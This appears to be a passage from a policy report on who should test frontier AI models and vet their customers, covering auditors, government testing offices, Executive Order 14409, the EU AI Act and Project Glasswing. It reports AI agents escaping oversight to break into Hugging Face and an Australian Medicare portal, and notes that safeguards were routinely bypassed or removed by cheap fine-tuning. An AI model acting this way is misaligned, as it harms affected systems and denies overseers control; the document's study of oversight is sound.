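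Apollo won the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. It can't force OpenAI to hand anything over, but it can report that OpenAI refused, and readers can then give the findings less weight. Financial auditors already do something similar when a client withholds evidence without good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same.

Goodfire is a harder case. An evaluator can usefully help a developer improve its models, but if it later evaluated those models, it would be judging its own work. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to strictly separate auditing from other services. The evaluators' sources of income also raise a question about their independence.

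OpenAI's earlier experiment with outsiders was much smaller. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days in total at the company after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later complained that the agents' analyses often left out key details or got things wrong.

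Six people for four months is a large improvement on that. But unless Apollo has grown much since January, the pilot will occupy about a third of its staff at a single developer. The field could not do the same at every leading company without a lot of hiring.

### The American and British testing offices

CAISI, the American testing office, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models with reduced safeguards. Testing these versions can reveal much more than testing the ordinary ones, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

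The earlier agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests or cover every leading developer.

The UK AI Security Institute is the larger office. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and single it out for how much it publishes about its methods and findings. In 2024 the American and British offices jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and whether its safeguards could be bypassed. Testers could routinely bypass them. Anthropic released the model in October, and the offices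 published their results in November.

Testing of this kind has led to repairs. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A developer has strong reason to fix flaws that are easy to repair and embarrassing to leave. It might be less willing to act on a finding that called for a long delay, and neither office could have enforced one.

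CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less useful to the public. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, it has stopped publishing its regular assessments and has no permanent head. One director lasted a few days and the next a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year. Its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could let politicians soften or bury unwelcome findings.

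The office still does some technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the office developed with Scale AI. The questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about half the answers right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The test's developers kept the questions private so that models could not train on them. Scale, which published the results, also sells training data to AI developers.

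### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was losing its directors, President Trump gave a larger part in testing to the intelligence services. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The testing provisions are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
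2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of government networks, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director consults the National Cyber Director and other officials first.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
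5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get the model early.

The 30-day access period is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still stay within the framework. Even the full 30 days is only about as long as a short AAL-1 audit. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or models that act against their instructions. Access is also tied to an upcoming release, whereas the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI on the company's own work.

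The order contains no power to block a model that does badly, and it states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers do not take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework. The White House did not publish the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and the government has refused a records request for it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner also asks whether it prevents developers from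 sharing models with foreign governments.

Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written in late June, calls it an involuntary licensing system in practice. By then the administration had ended public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics.

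An analysis published by Just Security instead emphasizes that the order cites no statute permitting licensing, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it without one. Both views can be true, because a developer that wants government contracts and goodwill may comply with a request that no judge would enforce. If so, a bad result on a secret benchmark can prevent a launch, and the developer has no published standard it can use to contest the result.

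### One agency as author and judge

The Director of the NSA has a say in both setting the standard and applying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this process has no outside experts to catch mistakes. If the benchmark measured the wrong thing, the agency would apply the wrong threshold to one model after another, and developers and the public would have no way of noticing. Classification makes the problem worse, because academic researchers often find a benchmark's faults by trying it out.

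The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

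This would put a second group of experts between the developer and the NSA at fairly low cost. The centres would be independent of the developers, but much less independent of the government. They already work for the agencies that the order put in charge of the benchmark, and the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate them. A centre that told the NSA its benchmark was poor would be criticising part of its main customer. The arrangement would probably catch technical errors, but it would offer less protection if an administration wanted a particular answer, and the public would still see nothing.

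### When public bodies should do the testing

Stein and colleagues separated the tasks in an audit by comparing nine auditing regimes, and used the comparison to recommend who should examine advanced AI. They would involve public bodies directly in safety-critical tests that need gray-box or white-box access, because the possible harm is severe, the information is sensitive and the cost of verifying a developer's claims is high. They would leave most black-box tests, and audits of company governance and security, to private firms under public supervision, because other industries already have firms that do similar work.

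Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do the deep examinations as well, while governments set the rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. Their main argument concerns expertise, since governments pay less than AI companies and struggle to keep specialists and to adapt quickly to new kinds of model. CAISI's recent history fits this description, but the British institute does not. By the paper's estimates, it has more technical staff than METR and Apollo have employees combined. A government can evidently hire these specialists if it pays enough, so the argument about expertise depends partly on government budgets.

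Those budgets would have to be large. Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. Brundage and colleagues count roughly that many people in the entire field. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 50 specialists at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. A rule that reserved deep testing for public bodies would leave much of it undone in the United States for the next few years, while private evaluators are already working inside OpenAI.

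Government is better placed to run some tests because they involve secrets. The NSA knows methods of attack that it can't share with a private auditor, and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information. But the hospital in Melbourne can't rely on classified results it isn't allowed to see, and neither could Australian officials unless the Americans briefed them. Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer publish a summary of each audit, which the auditor confirms is fair. A testing office could likewise publish which version it examined, for how long and for which dangers, while keeping the test questions secret.

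Private and public examiners face different pressures. Apollo and METR need the developer to invite them back. CAISI needs the support of an administration that promotes the American AI industry and lets the industry do much of its own policing. Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating power, because the same government would regulate the companies, use their models for national security and vouch for their safety. These different pressures are a good reason to want both kinds of examiner for the most dangerous capabilities, even if they duplicate some work, since a developer and a president will not always object to the same findings.

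In the United States, neither independent auditors nor government testing offices can examine much without the developer's consent. OpenAI chose its four evaluators and agreed terms with each, CAISI works under voluntary agreements, and under Executive Order 14409 the developer decides whether to submit a model. A legal right of access would probably help either group more than settling which is better, because a developer could no longer end an examination by withdrawing permission.

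## The case for checking in the country of use

The European Union has had a legal right to examine foreign developers' models since August 2026. Few other places that import AI have a similar right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Australia and South Korea. Only 22% of the provisions it identified on assessing, testing, prohibiting or reporting AI risks were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

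The first argument for giving the country of use a larger role is that the harm occurs there. If an AI triage assistant in a Melbourne hospital sends a man with a heart attack back to the waiting room and he dies, Australian health officials have to explain his death. The American testing office has no duty to count such cases and has lately worked on cyberattacks and chemistry.

Australians also have more control over an Australian regulator than over a foreign one. After the Medicare break-in, their government tabled documents in parliament, a cross-agency review made 18 recommendations, and a parliamentary committee advised the prime minister on new rules. California's incident reports go to officials whom Australians cannot vote out or summon. But voters can judge a regulator only on what it finds out, and Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

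Some risks also depend on conditions that exist only where people use the system. Melbourne nurses write in local abbreviations and use Australian brand names for drugs, and another hospital's notes might not be in English. The assistant's permissions matter even more. A nurse can overrule the assistant if it only suggests a priority, but if the hospital lets it reorder the queue, the same wrong answer moves a patient down the list before anyone has read it. The hospital sets these permissions, perhaps years after the developer finished its tests.

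Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. The machine lost money at first, but did much better after Anthropic improved the models and oversight tools. The same system then ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This was a small case, not a controlled experiment, and journalists may try harder than most customers to trick a machine. Still, the good results in Anthropic's offices did not predict how the system would perform at the Journal.

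### Testing the whole system

Neumann and Singh make a more general argument for testing in context. They reviewed research on auditing language models and found that most audits examine either the model or the finished application. Audits of the model, or of one component such as a safety filter, usually hold everything else constant, so they miss what happens once an application builder adds prompts, databases and other companies' services. Audits of the application usually don't look inside it, so they may catch a bad result without showing which component caused it or who should fix it.

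Neumann and Singh call the way these components affect one another a cascade. A builder's instruction may weaken the developer's safeguard, or a filter may remove detail that a later component needs. Agents make this harder to test because they can choose their own tools as they work, so a system may call on different services the day after an examiner tests it.

The paper offers little evidence of how often this happens. It relies on the literature review and the invented mental-health chatbot described earlier, and reports no new experiment. It cites a study in which chains of small models performed worse as errors passed along them, which shows that the effect is possible. The paper does not show how many faults a whole-system test would catch that separate tests would miss. The methods it suggests, such as tracing data through each component, are still research proposals. Neumann and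 Singh want whole-system audits to complement tests of the model, not to replace them.

Their argument supports testing in context more directly than testing in a particular country. The Australian software firm could assemble the assistant in an American laboratory and test much of it there, but it couldn't reproduce the hospital's patient records, staff and permissions. A useful local test would run the assistant silently for a month while nurses made their usual decisions, then compare its decisions with theirs for every patient who turned out to be seriously ill.

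### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies mainly because they sell in the EU. It covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, and also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling a general-purpose model there. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of Article 54, the representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and provide the information needed by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the office. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk". The representative gives European officials a contact inside the EU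 but could not switch the model off.

The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. Their developers have extra duties to assess and reduce such risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signatories can expect fewer questions from the Commission, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.

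In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) sets out what the Commission can do:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code;
- require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the market;
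- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission would normally turn to an evaluation when the documents proved insufficient or its panel of scientific experts raised an alert. It can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests included questions about security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of models after release, copyright and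 training data.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and on 6 November it sent further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In July, Commission officials had said that both companies briefed them before making incidents public, so the reporting channel worked for some incidents and failed for others.

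In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* points out that the act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and, if necessary, to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, which may make the Commission slower to use its harsher powers.

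The act also regulates "high-risk" uses, including medical triage, and these rules come closest to what the argument for local checks calls for. A hospital in Lyon using the triage assistant would have to assign competent people to oversee it, use suitable input data, monitor the system and keep logs. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to a national authority. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then, European officials can't enforce these duties on the hospital, although they can already demand access to a model in California.

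### China, South Korea and Australia

China checks many AI services before they open to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this works as an approval before launch. Under an accompanying technical standard, which lists 31 risks, the provider or an outside tester it hires draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

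The Chinese system tests models in the local language and against local law, as supporters of local checks want. The risks it lists include discrimination and the violation of other people's rights, but also content that offends "core socialist values". A government with the power to keep unsafe services off the market can also use it against politically unwelcome ones. Chinese authorities can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the filing system mostly checks Chinese developers, and other countries can learn little from it about how to examine a foreign one.

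South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local agent. Schwab and colleagues find that South Korea and the EU are the only places in their sample with binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess systemic risks. The Korean duties fall on "AI business operators", a category that includes developers and deployers, so both the American developer and a Korean hospital's software supplier could be responsible. Fines under the act are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said at the outset that it would impose none for at least a year. A company like OpenAI would have more reason to worry about losing Korean customers than about paying the fine.

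On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a plan to regulate frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. They would have to maintain security controls across development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

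The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or the size of the penalties, and it has yet to define a frontier company or a reportable incident. It must also decide what an independent evaluation involves, which will largely determine how useful the plan is. An evaluator with access to unreleased versions and internal logs might have found the weaknesses behind the summer's incidents, but one with an ordinary customer account would have had little chance. The announcement also left open whether information in an incident report could later be used against the company that submitted it. Limiting that use would encourage companies to report early, but too much protection would make the promised penalties hard to apply.

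### Skill, access and withheld products

Critics of local checks reply that hospitals understand medicine but not machine learning. This is a good objection to having hospitals test for dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one to having them test a triage tool, because their staff know what a missed stroke looks like and can find out what happened to the patient. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, cites American banking as a precedent. In 2011, after the financial crisis, supervisors told banks to manage the risk that a quantitative model was wrong, even if a vendor had built it, and to have informed people who had not built the model challenge it. Small banks could do less of this than large ones, but they still had to do some.

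Banks may have found this easier than hospitals would, because they employ many people who understand statistics. The essay also concedes that developers are better placed for some work, such as studying the inside of a model or spotting patterns of attack across all their customers. A hospital could reasonably hire a specialist firm to run the test and still decide for itself whether the result was good enough.

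The country of use can also put its experts in a public body, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. The EU's staff is smaller. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect, although 60 independent scientists also advise the AI Office (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report cited by Christoph recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A smaller country could hardly match that and would have to rely partly on other countries' tests.

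Access is harder to get than skill, because most countries of use can't compel it. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost no evaluation body in their sample the power to act on its findings. Rules in these countries also address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so officials often can't step in until someone has misused a system.

A country that passes a strong law may find that developers stop selling there. The Melbourne hospital would lose a tool that might have saved more patients than it harmed. Developers already decide which governments see their restricted models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model while Anthropic had not yet made a similar offer, as iTnews reported in *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity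 agency before August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. These events don't show that regulation caused Anthropic to hold back.

A developer also loses more by leaving a larger market, so it would give up far more by abandoning the EU than by abandoning Australia. It may have a cheaper option. One argument that Schwab and colleagues review is that a company can sell an identical model everywhere, supply full documentation to Europe and give other countries the minimum. Building the model is the expensive part, and a second set of documents costs little. The counter-argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, which is costly to customise for each market, so signatories will probably apply them worldwide. If so, an Australian hospital would get some of the benefit of European rules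 without Australia having to enforce them, but the hospital would still lack the documents it needs to confirm this.

### Market entry and the Medicare incident

The Medicare break-in is a hard case for relying on checks at market entry. OpenAI had not sold the agent to Services Australia or anyone else, and the agent reached the portal over the internet from the company's own systems. Even if Australia had tested or banned every AI product on its market, the agent could still have broken in.

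A law can reach further if it uses market access as a reason to regulate the whole company, including its laboratory. The four regimes differ on this. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a similar agent entered a government portal in each place.

| Regime | What brings a foreign developer under it | Would it cover the agent in the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a model or system on the market, or output that people use in the EU | Perhaps. The act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said that such incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment |
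| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public | No. The measures exclude research that is not open to the public |
| South Korea | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users | Unclear. A break-in at a government portal may affect neither |
| Australia (planned) | Wishing to operate in the country, if the company counts as a frontier developer | Probably, because the security controls would cover development |

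The Australian plan fits this incident best, as expected, since it was announced on the same day as the review of the incident. But it would apply only to companies that want Australian business. A foreign developer with no interest in Australia could run the same kind of agent, and the regulator would have nothing to withhold from it. The review also recommends considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. This would not depend on sales, but it would need cooperation from the country where the developer is based.

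A strict reporting deadline might have removed most of the delay between OpenAI documenting the break-in and telling Services Australia, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice the break-in sooner. That would have required better monitoring inside OpenAI while the agent was running, and an Australian regulator could have checked that monitoring only with access to the company's systems in the United States.

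## Who should check the customer

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Even a developer that knows its model well can know very little about its users, which is a reason to ask whether someone else should check access.

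### What each party knows about a customer

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm in Melbourne to look for weaknesses in its network, and the firm wants a model that can write working attacks.

The developer sees the firm's account and, if it keeps records, what the firm asks the model to do. It might notice if the firm started probing a bank instead of the hospital. If a separate company hosts the model, that company knows who pays the bill and how much computing the firm uses. A government has sanctions lists and intelligence, and might know if one of the firm's directors works for a foreign spy agency. The firm, as the deployer, knows which employees should be on the job and whether any have recently resigned in anger.

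These checks also happen at different times. The host and the government can check the firm before it gets the model, but a criminal with valid documents would pass. Only someone monitoring how the firm uses the model, usually the developer or the host, would catch him.

Deployers know their staff better than anyone else, but they don't always control which AI tools their staff use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those were public tools that anyone can open in a browser. A hospital should find it easier to control a restricted model that needs a login.

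### Know-your-customer rules

"Know your customer" rules require businesses such as banks to verify who their customers are, and often to keep records and report certain transactions. American companies already have similar duties under export controls and sanctions, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out.

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed extending these rules to companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

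Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Biden signed the second in 2023 and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

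Even if the rule had been in force, it would have left large gaps. Its identity checks covered only foreign customers, although a host would probably have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign. Its reporting duty covered people training their own models, but someone planning a cyberattack can now use a finished one. Verifying a customer's identity also reveals little about their intentions. The Melbourne security firm could prove its registration and address even if it planned to rob the hospital.

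### Glasswing and Daybreak

Developers have set up their own checks for their most dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It wanted them to repair their own software before attackers had a similar model. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

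Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Such well-known organisations are also easy to identify and unlikely to be fronts for criminals, so Anthropic started with some of the easiest customers to check. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such capabilities. Many of them, such as volunteers who look after important programs from home, will be much harder to vet.

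Anthropic's answer is to sell one model under two levels of safeguards. In June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model. With Fable, anyone who asks about certain risky subjects gets a reply from an older, weaker model. Mythos lifts some of these safeguards for a small group of vetted customers.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a separate programme for life sciences. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Many scientists would therefore lose little by using the ordinary version, though a security team would lose much more.

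Vetted customers remain under some supervision. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. It is also preparing a system to monitor prompts stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible security customers who already have zero-retention agreements can keep them. Keeping no data protects these customers' secrets, but presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate them later.

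OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. In June 2026 the company added a partner programme that lets vetted security firms use its models to protect their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The specialised model it offered then, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was only slightly better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at reproducing known software flaws, scoring 85.6% against 81.8%. With GPT-6 Astra in September, the gap between the ordinary and Daybreak versions was far larger, though on a different test, so a mistake in vetting a Daybreak customer could now matter much more.

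A developer can also offer a dangerous capability inside a narrower product. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans can use Mythos 5 within Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. They get part of the benefit but can't give the model arbitrary tasks.

### The White House and trusted partners

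The White House had a say in Anthropic's choice of partners from early on. In the spring it rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Officials worried about the model's ability to exploit software flaws. They also thought Anthropic was short of computing power, and feared that more users would limit the government's own access. The government was itself a customer, and this second concern had nothing to do with whether the 70 companies were trustworthy.

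In June, Executive Order 14409 gave the government a formal role in deciding who gets access. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models* reported that more than 100 American organisations would regain access, and that their foreign employees could use the model without a separate export licence. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to approve customers one at a time for the restricted release of GPT-5.6.

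On 17 July CNBC went further in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two unnamed people who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. One said that partners in future launches would need explicit government approval. CNBC linked this to Gold Eagle, a "clearinghouse" that the administration had launched that week to find and fix software flaws. Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relied on CNBC for the same account and don't independently confirm it.

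A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases, saying that companies took part voluntarily and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the events of June, when the government blocked two models and then decided who could regain access to one of them. But those events don't prove that CNBC's sources were right about later launches. The White House order assigns the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, and does not mention it choosing customers. In late November Anthropic was inviting applications for Mythos 5.2 through its own programmes and mentioned no government approval for applicants. Outsiders still can't tell who makes the final decision.

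The Federation of American Scientists objects that without published criteria for what makes a partner trusted, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It wants NIST to set criteria based on an organisation's function, with advice from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect comes close to such a criterion, and an applicant could at least dispute the number. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

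The administration hasn't published the list of partners either (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). There is a reasonable case for keeping the list secret, because it would show attackers where to look for a powerful model. The case for hiding the criteria is weaker. Impostors might use them to write better applications, but the government could publish the criteria and keep its methods of detecting impostors secret. Without published criteria, it is hard to tell whether a rejected company failed a security check or merely lacked connections in Washington. The order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced security tools, and such applicants seldom have those connections.

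Some objections came from people close to the process. Techzine reported that Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but said the government shouldn't decide which organisations get access. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Altman's view fits OpenAI's commercial interest in selling access, but the government's interest as a customer is also a problem.

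The government could share what it knows without choosing the customers. Homeland Security Newswire notes that a presidential memorandum from June lists help with vetting personnel among the ways defence and intelligence agencies may assist AI companies. If agencies also helped vet customers, they could warn a developer about the spy on the Melbourne firm's board and let the developer decide whether to give the firm access. The law would already require the developer to refuse applicants on a sanctions list.

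### Resale and open weights

An access check usually covers only the next organisation in the chain. In the case of the triage assistant, the cloud company has records on the Australian software firm, the firm has a contract with the hospital, and the hospital knows the nurse. If the software firm secretly resold its access, its buyers' requests would arrive under the firm's account. The developer might notice a strange request but couldn't tell who had sent it. Even a very large customer can reach a model through another company's contract, as ByteDance did with its licence for OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

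The proposed US rule tried to deal with this by also putting duties on foreign resellers, but the US government would have struggled to check their files abroad. A developer could instead require every reseller to attach a separate code to each final user's requests. The developer could then block one abusive user without knowing the person's name or cutting off the reseller's other users, although a dishonest reseller could still invent the codes.

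This arrangement is not possible with open-weight models. As Gomes describes, anyone can run them on a home computer with free tools such as Ollama, where the developer cannot see how they are used. A website could ask for a passport before each download, but the first person to pass could give copies to everyone else. The model's built-in safeguards are also weak protection, because a user can remove them in minutes by training the model on a few dozen examples. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents on the company's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI could look at those training examples and close the account.

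Open models also reduce what strict checks on closed ones can achieve. On the same day as CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that largely matched the performance of Fable and GPT-5.6. If an open model is just as good at attacking computers, vetting customers for the closed one mostly inconveniences honest people. Kimi K3's general performance doesn't show that it is as good at this, since a model can be strong overall and weaker at cyberattacks. Checks can also be valuable if they only delay attackers briefly. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and Glasswing's partners could use that time to repair their software.

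People who described the White House framework to Nolan said it excludes open-weight models. Some smaller developers would welcome fewer rules, but others fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers had largely missed the preview of the framework.

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people towards unmonitored tools. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as chip smuggling and the growing number of open models, though low prices may explain that growth better than access checks do. The paper's remedy includes subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and chips that can report what they are running. Such chips could restore a check after a model is released, but the many chips already in use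 would lack the feature.

### Screening 10 million users

Suppose a hosted model has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and the developer screens all of them with a test that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test would catch 99 of the malicious users but also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged users would be malicious.

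Now suppose the developer screens only the 20,000 people who ask for a dangerous capability, such as writing working cyberattacks. This group includes all 100 malicious users, and the test is just as accurate.

| | Screening all users | Screening applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious users found | 99 | 99 |
| Innocent people flagged | 99,999 | 199 |
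| Malicious share of those flagged | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 3 |

The developer finds the same 99 people in both cases. The second screen works better because malicious users make up a much larger share of the people it covers.

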